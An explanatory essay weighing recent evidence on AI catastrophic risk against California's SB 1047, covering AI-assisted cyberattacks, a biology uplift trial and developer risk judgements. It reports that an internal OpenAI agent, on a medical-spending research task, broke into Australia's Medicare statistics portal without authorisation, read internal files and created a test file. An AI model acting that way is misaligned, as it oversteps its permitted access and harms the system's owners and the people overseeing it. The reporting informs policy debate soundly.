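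The details are less alarming than the headline. According to the NCSC, attackers aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and the agents' tools give them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. Martin's report gives no figures for the rise. The NCSC had earlier forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers would still be needed. The recent attacks don't refute that forecast, since they are mostly familiar attacks carried out faster and more cheaply.

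In a different kind of incident, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026 without an attacker directing it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) arranges documents tabled in parliament into a timeline. The documents show that the agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

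OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff took almost 36 hours to notice it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

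The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is weak evidence of what customers' agents do. But SB 1047's duties began before a model's release, and the bill covered crimes that models commit without supervision. The breach resembled those crimes, though it was far below the scale the bill required. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

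### Biological weapons

The best independent evidence on biology is more reassuring, but it concerns older models. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Half could use only the internet, without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

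Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent of the other group), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since it doesn't cover newer models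 or tools built on top of them. The trial also didn't test trained biologists. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder, because the participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to combine the steps into one project.

Anthropic's more recent judgement is less reassuring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its assessment of another model, Anthropic defines that threshold as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons and requires a model to stand in for rare experts.

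Anthropic is assessing its own product here, and critics accuse it of advertising its models as dangerously good. The judgement also led it to restrict what customers can do with the model, which has a cost. MCNAIR's outside review of the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, a related model, found that most of the case for staying below the higher threshold depended on tests run by people, who found the model's strategic judgement and technical guidance inadequate. Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests. Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial, so both findings can be right.

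Evidence of actual attempts is weaker still. In September, Anthropic reported blocking research that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case, a request for help with a grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Scientists do apply for grants to do such work, and Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). Eight days later, Newsom's order cited "apparent" attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, an important qualification if the order was referring to these cases.

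### How far is an incident from a catastrophe?

None of these incidents is known to have come close to the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The Medicare breach is still evidence about larger incidents because it removed one reason for thinking them impossible, the belief that AI agents don't attack outside systems unless somebody tells them to. It also showed that a developer may take weeks to notice. But breaking into a statistics portal is much easier than shutting down a power grid, and the NCSC's finding that basic precautions work is a reason to expect many larger attacks to fail.

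Such behaviour may be very rare and still matter, because companies run so many agents. Something that happens once in 100 million runs would happen ten times in a billion runs. Most of those events would do little damage, so one would expect a long series of harmless incidents whether or not a rare one could be disastrous.

The new evidence is least relevant to extinction. An agent that hacks a portal while looking for health statistics isn't trying to take over anything, and Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing the wrong goals as low. People who called extinction speculative in 2023 can still do so, but it is harder to defend calling SB 1047's concerns hypothetical, because the bill also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and crimes committed by unsupervised models. Those concerns are still hypothetical in the sense that no such catastrophe has happened,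 but people have observed AI doing some of the things that could lead to one.

AI-assisted hacking has also become a present harm, so people who want lawmakers to focus on present harms now have a reason to care how developers test their agents. But not every rule for frontier models would address it well. The NCSC found attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access, and a law that covers only the most expensive models would miss some of those open models.
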